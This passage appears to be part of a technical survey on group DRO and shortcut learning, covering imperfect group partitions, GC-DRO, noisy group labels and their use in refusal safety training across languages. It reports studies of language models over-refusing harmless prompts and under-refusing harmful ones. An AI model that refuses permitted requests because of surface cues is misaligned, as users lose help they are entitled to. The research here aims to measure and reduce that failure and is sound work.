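A large group can reveal a failure that affects a whole language or type of harm, which single-prompt groups cannot. But group DRO gives every example in a group the same weight, which is a problem when the group contains several different failures. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect on a classifier of toxic tweets. Worst-group accuracy was 34.3% with the average objective and 56.0% with group DRO over one partition, but only 35.2% with group DRO over a coarser partition of the same tweets.

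### Clean and imperfect partitions

Zhou and colleagues start from an ideal dataset in which every combination of shortcut feature and label is equally common. For portraits sorted by hair colour, that means equal numbers of blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women. Gender then carries no information about hair colour, so relying on it doesn't help a model predict the label.

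A clean partition has one group for each combination of shortcut feature and label. Weighting these groups equally produces the ideal dataset, in which the shortcut is useless for predicting the label, so the uncertainty set includes that dataset. In an imperfect partition, the groups contain several combinations, and no mixture of the groups matches the ideal dataset. Group DRO still protects performance on every mixture of the groups, but not on the ideal dataset. Even a clean partition covers only the shortcuts the developer has listed, so an unlisted weakness can remain.

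A network can learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule even when every training label is correct. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network to apply a fixed rule that turns a string of characters into a digit. Every training string also contained a marked segment that gave the answer by itself. The network scored 100% on new strings with the marked segment and 10.26% on strings without it, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

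### Why weighting a whole group can fail

The paper explains the problem using an abstract example with two groups of equal size. The counts below are for a concrete version, in which comments are either toxic or harmless and slang is the shortcut.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, toxic | 200 | 100 |
| Slang, harmless | 0 | 100 |
| No slang, toxic | 100 | 0 |
| No slang, harmless | 100 | 200 |

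Across both groups, 75% of the comments with slang are toxic, compared with 25% of those without. Weakening the link between slang and toxicity requires putting more weight on harmless comments with slang, which are all in group 2. But group 2 also contains 200 harmless comments without slang and no toxic ones, so extra weight on the group strengthens the link between the absence of slang and harmlessness.

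| Weight on group 2 | Toxic share with slang | Toxic share without slang |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

If q is the weight on group 1, the toxic share is 0.5 + 0.5q among examples with slang and 0.5q among those without it. The difference is 50 percentage points for any q, so no weighting of the two groups makes slang uninformative about toxicity. Under a clean partition, each row of the first table would be its own group, and equal weights would bring both shares to 50%.

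### Toxic tweets in four dialects

The tweets came from a dataset of about 100,000 that annotators had labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful. The dataset doesn't record the writers' dialects, so Zhou and colleagues used an existing classifier to assign each tweet to one of four varieties of English. The labels differ greatly between the four varieties.

| | Tweets | Abusive (%) | Normal (%) |
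|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 63,880 | 17.7 | 65.4 |
| African American English | 12,415 | 59.5 | 20.6 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 10,395 | 64.5 | 25.4 |
| Other | 13,306 | 13.3 | 51.8 |

Of the tweets in African American English, 59.5% are labeled abusive and 20.6% normal, so a classifier can learn to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse and mark ordinary tweets as abusive. The clean partition crosses the four dialects with the four labels to make 16 groups, while the imperfect partition uses only the four dialects. Under the imperfect partition, giving African American English more weight in group DRO doesn't change the proportions of labels within it, so the dialect predicts abuse as well as before.

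Zhou and colleagues also tried a partition that needs no labels. They converted each tweet into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used K-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the tweets into eight clusters. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with each partition and averaged the results over five runs. Whichever partition they used for training, they measured worst-group accuracy on the clean groups, after merging those with fewer than 100 test tweets into one. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

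| | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 34.3 | 79.7 |
| Group DRO, dialect and label (16 groups) | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO, dialect only (4 groups) | 35.2 | 79.6 |
| Group DRO, clusters (8 groups) | 32.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO did about as well as ordinary training on both measures when it used the dialect groups or the clusters. The differences in worst-group accuracy were no larger than the variation between runs. Sampling the four dialects equally often lowered worst-group accuracy to 26.1%, although the same approach reached 55.4% with the 16 clean groups.

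Better tuning would not have fixed the imperfect partitions, because the researchers already chose the model for every method by its performance on the worst clean group in the validation set. Correct validation groups were enough to make Just Train Twice work, as described earlier, but that method can upweight individual training examples. Group DRO over dialects cannot weight normal tweets differently from abusive ones in the same dialect, whichever settings the developer picks.

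Errors in the dialect labels can't explain the difference either, because both partitions used the same predicted dialects. The partitions differ only in whether they separate the toxicity labels. Failing to separate them is a much more serious fault than the random errors in Chen and colleagues' swapping test, which diluted the vulnerable group without changing its character.

Even with the clean groups, the classifier was wrong on 44% of the worst group, and its average accuracy fell by nearly 10 points. The scores also measure agreement with the annotators, so if the annotators misread some tweets in African American English as abusive, a classifier that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

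### The same failure in portraits and sentence pairs

For the other two datasets, Zhou and colleagues built partitions whose groups conflict by design. They divided the CelebA portraits into two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

Blond men, the combination that ordinary training neglects, are all in group 2, where dark-haired women outnumber them 35 to 1. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with the four clean groups but 42.9% with these two, close to ordinary training's 40.1%.

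The conflict is slightly weaker here than in the slang example. Giving each portrait in group 2 about 4.7 times the weight of one in group 1 would make blond hair equally common among men and women. Gender would then carry no information about hair colour, although only about 8% of each gender would be blond. But group DRO shifts weight towards the group with the higher loss, not towards the mixture that removes the shortcut, and this evidently did not lead to a good model.

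In MultiNLI, negation words tend to appear in contradictions. The researchers split these words into two sets, "nobody" and "nothing" in one and "no" and "never" in the other, and trained on three groups. In the first group, every pair with a word from the first set was a contradiction and no pair with a word from the second set was. The second group had the opposite pattern, and the third had no negation words. Worst-group accuracy was 69.7% with these groups, compared with 77.9% with clean groups and 70.8% with ordinary training. Group DRO had put most of its weight on the large third group, from which the model could not learn anything about negation words.

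### Weights for examples within a group

The paper's repair, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), keeps the group weights and adds a second set of weights inside each group. For a group with n_g of the N training examples, it works as follows:

1. Sort the group's examples by their current loss.
2. Give those with the highest losses a weight of 1/β, where β is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. Give the rest a weight of n_g/N.
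4. Multiply each of these by the weight of the group, which changes during training as in group DRO.

The share of examples that get the higher weight is

β · (N − n_g) / (N − β · n_g),

which makes the average weight within the group equal to one. The share is smaller in large groups, so that a few hard examples stand out there. With β = 0.25, the setting for the tweets, it works out at about 11% of the tweets in White-aligned English and 23% of those in African American English. In both groups these tweets have a weight of 4, but the remaining tweets have a weight of 0.64 in the first dialect and only 0.12 in the second. About 90% of the weight within African American English therefore falls on its hardest tweets. If the classifier mistakes normal tweets in this dialect for abuse, they will be among them.

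This freedom is enough to solve the slang example. Tripling the weight of the 100 harmless comments with slang in group 2 and the 100 toxic comments without slang in group 1 gives every combination of slang and toxicity a total weight of 300, which group weights alone cannot do.

The next table compares the two methods on the imperfect partitions, in per cent.

| | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, GC-DRO | Average, group DRO | Average, GC-DRO |
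|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by dialect | 35.2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| Tweets by cluster | 32.8 | 45.1 | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| CelebA | 42.9 | 82.9 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | 69.7 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 84.8 |

GC-DRO recovered most of the worst-group accuracy lost to the imperfect partition on CelebA and MultiNLI, and somewhat more than half on the tweets grouped by dialect. Average accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the tweets and CelebA. Group DRO with clean groups lowered the average by a similar amount on the tweets, so much of the drop there probably comes from training for the worst group at all. On CelebA, however, group DRO with clean groups did better than GC-DRO on both measures, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% and an average of 92.3%.

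GC-DRO still depends on correct groups in the validation set. Zhou and colleagues used these groups to select models. On the tweets, they also updated the weights within groups only when accuracy on the worst validation group fell. The standard deviation between runs on the tweets was nearly 7 points. The paper doesn't compare GC-DRO with a version that reweights individual examples and ignores the groups, so the contribution of the imperfect groups is unknown. It could be small for the clusters, which had not helped group DRO.

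Like other methods that upweight hard examples, GC-DRO can upweight mislabelled ones. The risk is greatest in small groups, where the hardest examples receive nearly all the weight.

### Sixty-four groups that still worked

Group DRO can still help when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without using gender labels in training. They used a related attribute instead, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Crossing these five attributes with hair colour made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong regularisation.

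Using the wrong groups therefore lowered the score by about 8 points in this experiment and 43 in the two-group one. The networks and training settings differed, but the structure of the groups is a good explanation for the gap. Everyone in each of the 64 groups has the same hair colour, and lipstick separates most men from most women. Blond men are therefore concentrated in the groups for blond people without lipstick, and giving those groups extra weight emphasises blond men without also emphasising thousands of dark-haired women.

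The four irrelevant attributes split the useful groups into smaller ones without removing any mixture. Group DRO can still give both halves of a divided group the weights they had before, so the uncertainty set can only grow. Merging groups, however, can remove the mixture that training needs. The researchers replaced gender with lipstick and used 64 groups in the same experiment, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 8-point loss. The dataset was also large, with about 2,500 portraits per group on average, while most safety datasets would leave far fewer examples in each of 64 groups.

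### When the group labels are uncertain

A developer may choose the right groups and still not know which examples belong to them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied this problem for fairness rules, which require a model to perform similarly across groups such as races or genders. They proved that if a model satisfies such a rule on mislabelled groups, there is a limit to how badly it can break the rule on the true ones.

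An example shows why a limit exists. Suppose a program labels 100 prompts as Yoruba and the model fails on 4 of them. Ten of the 100 are really in another language, and the program has missed ten real Yoruba prompts. In the worst case, the 4 failures are all on real Yoruba prompts and the model also fails on all ten missed prompts, so the true failure rate is 14%. If half the labels were wrong and the program missed 50 real Yoruba prompts, the rate could be as high as 54%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

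Wang and colleagues also developed two training methods that guarantee fairness on the true groups. In two case studies, they found that these methods did better than trusting the noisy labels. According to Zhou and colleagues, the methods rely on an estimate of how the noisy groups relate to the true ones. A developer could get such an estimate for languages by having people check a sample of the labels.

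Sometimes only a small part of the data has group labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues trained models with group labels for about 10% of the examples. Their method, Worst-off DRO, assigns the other examples to groups so that the weighted loss is as high as possible, while keeping each group's size close to an estimate from the labelled part. In practice, this places examples with high losses in small groups that already have a high weight. If the true assignment meets the size constraint, the loss that the method minimises is at least as high as the true worst-group loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on the minority group.

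| | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Income data | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO, all labels | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

On every dataset, Worst-off DRO beat the other two methods that lacked full labels, but on CelebA it recovered only 4 of the 35 points that full labels would have gained. Discarding the unlabelled examples did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds, discarding them left 508 photographs, only 5 from the minority group.

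The method's estimate of group sizes also assumes that labels are missing at random. In safety data, labels may be missing mainly for unusual languages or for requests that annotators found hard to classify. When this assumption is doubtful, Lokhande and colleagues let the group sizes deviate further from the estimate, but that permits more group assignments and makes the objective more pessimistic.

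Another approach is to guess the missing labels and keep track of how sure each guess is. Lokhande and colleagues avoided guessing because a wrong guess about a person's race or gender could do harm, but this is less of a concern for the language of a prompt. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on a small labelled set and use it to estimate the probability p_ig that example i belongs to group g. With ℓ_i for the example's loss, the loss of the group becomes

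L_g = Σ_i p_ig · ℓ_i / Σ_i p_ig.

A photograph with a pond and a meadow in the background might count as 0.6 of an example in the water group and 0.4 in the land group. The method also adds Sagawa and colleagues' correction for small groups, using the sum of the probabilities as the size of the group.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is the set of online comments used to test Just Train Twice.

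| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 63.2 | 47.2 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| Group DRO, all labels | 90.7 | 88.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 |
| Group probabilities | 91.0 | 90.0 | 78.9 | 73.6 |

The probabilities did at least as well as full labels, although they came from a classifier trained only on the labelled validation set. The difference was within run-to-run variation on Waterbirds, about equal to it on CelebA and slightly larger than it on MultiNLI. When Ghosal and Li rounded the probabilities to a single group per image, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.0% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 90.0% to 88.6% on CelebA. The approach would suit prompts that mix two languages, since each prompt could count partly towards both.

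These results look much better than those for the dialect groups, but they concern a different problem. Ghosal and Li defined their groups by combining each shortcut feature with the label, so the groups did not mix different failures, and the only uncertainty was which examples belonged to which group. Perfectly accurate dialect labels would not have helped Zhou and colleagues if their groups still combined normal and abusive tweets.

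### A preference method with three levels

Jian and Yang's method for preference training (*TPO*, 2026) guards against three kinds of shift at once: in the proportions of the groups, in the prompts within a group, and in which answers people prefer. For the first, they use group weights, as Ramesh and colleagues did. For the second, they slightly change each prompt's internal representation in the direction that raises the loss most, and train on the result.

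For the third, they suppose that up to a share ρ of the preference labels could be reversed. With h again standing for the model's shift towards the preferred answer, the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β · h) + ρ · max(0, β · h).

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as h grows. With the added term, the loss stops falling once β · h reaches log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. This keeps the model from becoming extremely confident in preferences that may be wrong.

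The paper does not test what happens when the groups are wrong. In its main benchmark, where the preferences concern texts expressing fear or anger, the groups are six K-means clusters of prompts and answers. Jian and Yang don't compare these clusters with any other partition or score the models on known subpopulations. A model could therefore do well on its worst cluster and still fail seriously on a type of prompt that is spread across all six.

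Group weights also contributed very little. When the test set contained equal numbers from each cluster, worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 76.2% with ordinary DPO, 76.8% with group weights alone and 81.7% with all three parts. Altering the prompts alone gave 80.4%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other. One reason may be that the group weights could move at most 20 percentage points of weight away from the training proportions. The clusters ranged from 3% to 40% of the training data, and equalising them would have required moving about 32 points.

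Changing the prompts slightly can make a model less sensitive to small variations in wording, but it doesn't replace GC-DRO's weights within groups. If most prompts containing some word are harmful, most of the altered versions will be harmful too.

### Opposite failures in one language

A group of Yoruba prompts can have the same problem as the dialect groups. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so it refused too few harmful prompts and too many harmless ones in the same language. Suppose a developer puts equal numbers of both kinds in a single group. The table compares Qwen's measured behaviour with two useless alternatives. Answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones count as failures.

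| Behaviour in Yoruba | Failure rate, one group | Higher failure rate, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 48% | 57% |
| Refuses everything | 50% | 100% |
| Refuses nothing | 50% | 100% |

When harmful and harmless prompts share a single group, the three are almost indistinguishable, and extra weight on Yoruba pushes the model both to refuse more and to refuse less. Separate groups for the two kinds of prompt would show which fault is larger and let training target it.

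This separation is not enough if the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose 90% of Yoruba prompts with an alarming word are harmful, compared with 10% of those without one. Multiplying the weight of all Yoruba prompts by five leaves both percentages unchanged, so refusing whenever an alarming word appears is still right nine times out of ten. Weighting harmful and harmless prompts separately changes the percentages but cannot make them equal. To make them equal, the developer also has to separate prompts with and without alarming words, as in the four groups suggested earlier, and give the harmless prompts with such words as much weight as the harmful ones.

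A developer who has no reliable list of alarming words in Yoruba could instead weight the prompts within the group, as GC-DRO does. Someone who reads Yoruba would then need to check the prompts with the highest loss, because a bad translation or a wrong label also raises the loss.

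## Groups that leave a weakness out: mending one shortcut and exposing another

The dialect groups failed because each one mixed tweets that needed opposite treatment. Groups can also fail when they account perfectly for one shortcut but leave out another that the developer doesn't know about. Training then makes the model rely less on the known shortcut, but sometimes more on the unknown one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this effect after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

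### Cars with two misleading cues

UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures built to study how mending one shortcut can expose another. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and a smaller object on the right. The task is to sort the cars into urban types, such as sedans, and country types, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as country roads, and country objects, such as farm animals, at the same 95% rates.

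The two cues vary independently, so both match the car in 90.25% of the pictures. Only the background misleads in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 4,000 training pictures of each type of car, so both cues mislead in 20 of them.

The researchers ran group DRO with labels for the background, the object or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from their reported averages and gaps.

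| | Same mixture as in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 97.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

When the groups were based on background labels, accuracy rose by almost 9 points where the background is misleading and fell by 17 points where the object is misleading. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of car type and background makes the background useless as a cue. But 95% of the objects in every group still match the car, so the object is as informative as before, and the model relies on it more.

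A developer with only background labels would not notice the damage. The test pictures contain matching and misleading objects in equal numbers, so the developer would see accuracy on all pictures with a misleading background rise from about 56% to 66%.

Inferring groups from a model's mistakes can also reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The results of Just Train Twice, which upweights a first model's errors, therefore depended on when that first model stopped training. Stopping after one pass narrowed the gap for misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the gap for misleading objects from 11.2 to 13.3. Stopping after two passes widened the background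 gap to 23.3 and narrowed the object gap to 5.3.

### A rule for which groups get worse

Li and colleagues left the theory to future work. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect in a simple linear model, which adds up the evidence from one real signal and several shortcuts. With logistic regression and unlimited data, the strength of each cue is

log[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the right label. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a strength of about 2.9, and one that is right 80% of the time has a strength of about 1.4.

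Alavi removes a shortcut by editing the training examples, for instance by giving every car a random background. The shortcut then carries no information about the label, and Alavi calls it "covered". In this model, giving equal weight to each group in a clean partition for the shortcut would result in the same mixture of examples, so the results also apply to groups. However, group DRO may produce different weights.

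For a group in which some shortcuts help and others mislead, the margin is

real signal + helpful uncovered shortcuts − misleading uncovered shortcuts.

The model gets the group right if the margin is above zero and wrong otherwise. Suppose the shape of the car has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 2.5. The table gives the margin for each group.

| | Both help | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
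|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Background covered | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Object covered | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Both covered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the model is right when only the object misleads, because the background and the car together outweigh the object (1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5). Covering the background removes its contribution of 2, so the margin drops to −1.5. In general, covering a helpful shortcut of strength s turns a correct group into an incorrect one exactly when the group's margin was above zero and no greater than s.

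The worst margin nevertheless improves, from −3.5 to −1.5. The group with the worst margin is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, and its margin equals the real signal minus the summed strengths of those shortcuts. Covering another shortcut removes its strength from that sum, so by Alavi's theorem worst-group accuracy can never fall as coverage grows.

This guarantee has two limits. In the example, covering the background leaves worst-group accuracy at zero, because a margin of −1.5 is still a failure, and the model now fails on two groups instead of one. The guarantee also concerns the worst case over every combination of shortcuts, including ones the developer has never thought of. A developer who tests only the two groups with a single misleading cue would see the worst margin fall from 0.5 to −1.5.

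The model gets every group right when the real signal is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined, so covering every shortcut isn't always necessary. With a signal of 3 instead of 1, covering either the background or the object would be enough. Covering the strongest shortcuts first gives the smallest sufficient set.

### Edits that change the meaning

An edit should change a shortcut and leave the real content alone. If a program that pastes new backgrounds into pictures also replaces the car in one of them, that picture keeps a label that no longer fits. Alavi calls such an edit a false accept when the program or person checking the edits approves it.

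False accepts make the real signal look less reliable in training, so its weight falls while the uncovered shortcuts keep theirs. The share of false accepts that the linear model can tolerate before its worst group fails is

(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is the reliability of the real signal, R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the DPO loss. Alavi tested the formula with a signal that was right 95% of the time and five shortcuts with strengths from 2.5 down to 0.4.

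| Shortcuts covered, strongest first | Predicted tolerance | Highest rate that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 7.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 24% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 38% |
| 5 | 50.0% | At least 40%, the highest tested |

Covering more shortcuts raises the tolerance for mistakes in the edits, while an imbalance between the labels lowers it. When all shortcuts are covered and the signal is nearly perfect, the tolerance equals the share of the rarer label, so it would be 20% in a dataset where 20% of the prompts are harmless.

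A single false accept can do the same damage in a model that fits its training data perfectly. Suppose an uncovered shortcut is right in every training example. The false accept's label contradicts the real signal but matches the shortcut, so the model can fit every example by following the shortcut. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The strongest penalty on large parameters that Alavi tried let the model tolerate up to 30 false accepts, and a penalty one tenth as strong let it tolerate up to five. Even one genuine example in which the shortcut is wrong makes the model give the real signal some weight again.

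### Simulations and photographs

Alavi compared the theory with simulations for 19,200 combinations of covered shortcuts, newly covered shortcut and group. In 99.4% of them, the theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same. When the developer edited only half of the training examples, though, covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

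The rule held less exactly for neural networks. Alavi trained one to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border, each of which indicated the correct animal 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on average but 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%, close to the limit of about 73% for a network using the animals alone. In groups where one shortcut was helpful and another was still misleading, covering the helpful one lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

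Accuracy on groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered was predicted to stay the same as coverage grew, but it fell by 8.5 points. The animals were hard to recognise, and the network had been getting some of them right only because of the remaining shortcuts. Average accuracy also fell to about 73%, which is a large loss if the shortcuts would have stayed reliable in use.

In a larger version with eight shortcuts, training against four of them lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only some of the other four were misleading. Training against known shortcuts therefore did not teach the network to ignore unknown ones.

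The effect was milder in photographs of birds, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group to 85.8%. Covering both raised it to 98.2%. The bird network had been trained beforehand on a large collection of photographs and could already recognise birds well, whereas the network for cats and dogs was trained from scratch.

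False accepts could cancel the benefit of the edits. With only the background covered, replacing the bird in 5% of the edited pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, which was lower than without edits. An invariance penalty, like those used to make a model treat different wordings alike, made the network more sensitive to these errors. At a false-accept rate of 10%, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

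### Edits made by other models

The edits in these experiments were exact because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. Developers will usually have to generate edits with another model. Alavi's method, PEEL, tries candidate edits, keeps those that change the classifier's score most, checks a sample of each type and retrains the classifier on the edits that remain. In one version, language and image models look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes, propose edits and make them. The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) for exact and generated edits. Spawrious contains pictures of dogs whose usual surroundings change between training and test.

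| | Average objective | Exact edits | Generated edits | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.2 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 80.5 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | Not available | 42.8 | 87.6 |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1 | Not available | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1 | Not available | 46.5 | 40.2 |

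Generated edits beat ordinary training on five of the six datasets, but group DRO with correct labels for every shortcut beat generated edits on five. A developer who can label the groups reliably may therefore do better with labels than with generated edits.

The generated edits rarely damaged the birds or cars. Their main fault was that they often did nothing. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, although another model had confirmed that the edit was present. On CelebA, the edit that changed a person's gender failed the check because 11 of the 33 edits examined also seemed to change the hair colour or the person.

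Protecting the main object was essential. In a trial without protection, the image editor redrew the object in at least three quarters of the pictures. The checking model accepted many of these, and between 38.5% and 81.4% of the edits it accepted had altered the object.

The choice of test also matters when a model has many shortcuts. In the version with eight, changing one rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting flipped predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's score revealed all eight in every run. Replacing one alarming word in a prompt and counting how many refusals disappear could likewise understate how much a model relies on such words.

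### A bound that includes the checker's mistakes

Alavi also gives an audited certificate, an upper bound on a finished model's error that allows for bad edits. For each type of edit, a developer measures how often accepted edits change the model's prediction, and has a sample of them checked without error. Leaving out the allowances for sampling, the bound is

error on original examples + (share of predictions changed) / (1 − highest plausible share of false accepts),

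using the type of edit for which the second term is largest. If the error is 2%, edits change 3% of predictions and up to 10% of accepted edits may be bad, the bound is 2% + 3%/0.9 ≈ 5.3%.

The bound held in all 20 tests on the bird photographs, but it was loose, allowing an error of 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. It covers mixtures of examples that each have one edit, but not examples with several edits, so a model could pass on translated prompts and on slang and still fail on translated slang. The bound also doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits affect.

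The checker's decisions to accept or reject edits must also not depend on the model's errors. When a simulated checker rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the true error exceeded the bound in 98% of trials. A developer could accidentally cause this by discarding as "unnatural" the rewordings that a model handles badly.

### Rewritten sentences

Alavi's one experiment on text is closer to rewording prompts. BERT, a small language model, learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. A larger model rewrote the training pairs in 12 ways, such as adding a negation or making a sentence longer.

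Ordinary training scored 59.0% on HANS. An automatic method for selecting rewrites lowered the score to 56.6% with its first selection and raised it to 62.3% only after adding several more. Using all 12 kinds of rewrite equally scored 64.7%, at least as good as any method of selecting them. A method that used advance knowledge of the shared-word shortcut scored 69.8%. The search through the model's mistakes never identified that shortcut and found mostly differences in style.

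The automatic method searched for the rewrites that most changed BERT's predictions. In every run, it first chose longer sentences, the type of rewrite that a second checking model most often judged to have changed the right answer. Developers who search for the rewordings that most alter a model's refusals could make the same mistake, since a rewording may alter the response by changing what is being requested.

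### Templates and alarming words in refusal training

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two shortcuts in safety training. Models link refusal to alarming words and to the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message. One model came to depend more on the template during the first 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 60 steps, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which the researchers interpret as a shift from the template to alarming words. Rising over-refusal is only indirect evidence of such a shift, and nobody had tried to remove the template shortcut in that run.

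In the linear model, removing only one of the two shortcuts could make the language model less safe. Suppose the harmful intent of a request has a strength of 1, alarming words 2 and the template 2.5. A harmful request with alarming words but no template has a margin of 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the language model refuses it. If the developer then reduces over-refusal by training on harmless prompts with alarming words until those words no longer count, the margin falls to −1.5 and the language model answers the harmful request. Splitting harmful and harmless prompts by alarming words would not reveal this failure unless the tests also included prompts without the template.

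*DeShortcut-Align* deals with both shortcuts at once. It masks each word of a harmful request to find the words that most affect the refusal. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request using those words, and the model learns to answer it. The model also learns to give the same safe answers when the template is hidden. The researchers report that this cut over-refusal by more than 58% and the loss of safety without the template by up to 72%. Because the method addresses both shortcuts together, these figures can't show whether removing only one would have made the other worse.

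Translations and rewordings can serve as edits, just as new backgrounds can. Translating harmful and harmless prompts into the same languages in equal proportions stops language from predicting harm, provided each translation keeps the original intent. But if a program rewrites a request for help stalking a former partner as a question about staying in touch, and the example is still labelled for refusal, the model learns to refuse a harmless question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* acknowledges that when GPT-4o extracts the harmless parts of harmful prompts, it can miss subtle harmful intent or strip out useful context.

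Neither Li and colleagues nor Alavi trained a model to refuse requests, so the size of the effect in safety training is unknown. The tolerances in the table above are also not safe targets for a language model. Even in the cat and dog pictures, accuracy declined gradually as false accepts increased, without the linear model's sharp threshold. The theory also assumes that shortcuts occur independently within each label, but alarming words, templates and languages probably occur together in safety data.

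It also assumes that false accepts are spread evenly, but translation errors are likely to be concentrated in languages the translator handles poorly. A developer would therefore need to check each language separately. A sample of 50 translations per language can only show that the error rate is below about 6%, and for 23 languages that already means checking 1,150 prompts.

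## Languages crossed with harm categories: how many groups the data can support

A model can be safe in a language overall and still fail on one type of request in that language. To find such failures, a developer can cross languages with harm categories, so that Yoruba requests about fraud form one group and Yoruba requests about drugs another. Aziz and colleagues tested 23 languages. Crossing these with a detailed taxonomy of 45 harm categories makes 1,035 groups, or cells, each of which needs enough prompts of its own.

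### A failure that both sets of averages hide

Suppose a model has the following failure rates on harmful prompts, with the same number of prompts in each cell.

| | Fraud | Drugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each language and each category has a failure rate of 10%, but two of the four language-category cells have a rate of 18%. If the losses follow the same pattern, group DRO over languages or over categories would leave the weights equal. Only group DRO over the four cells would shift weight to the two that fail more often.

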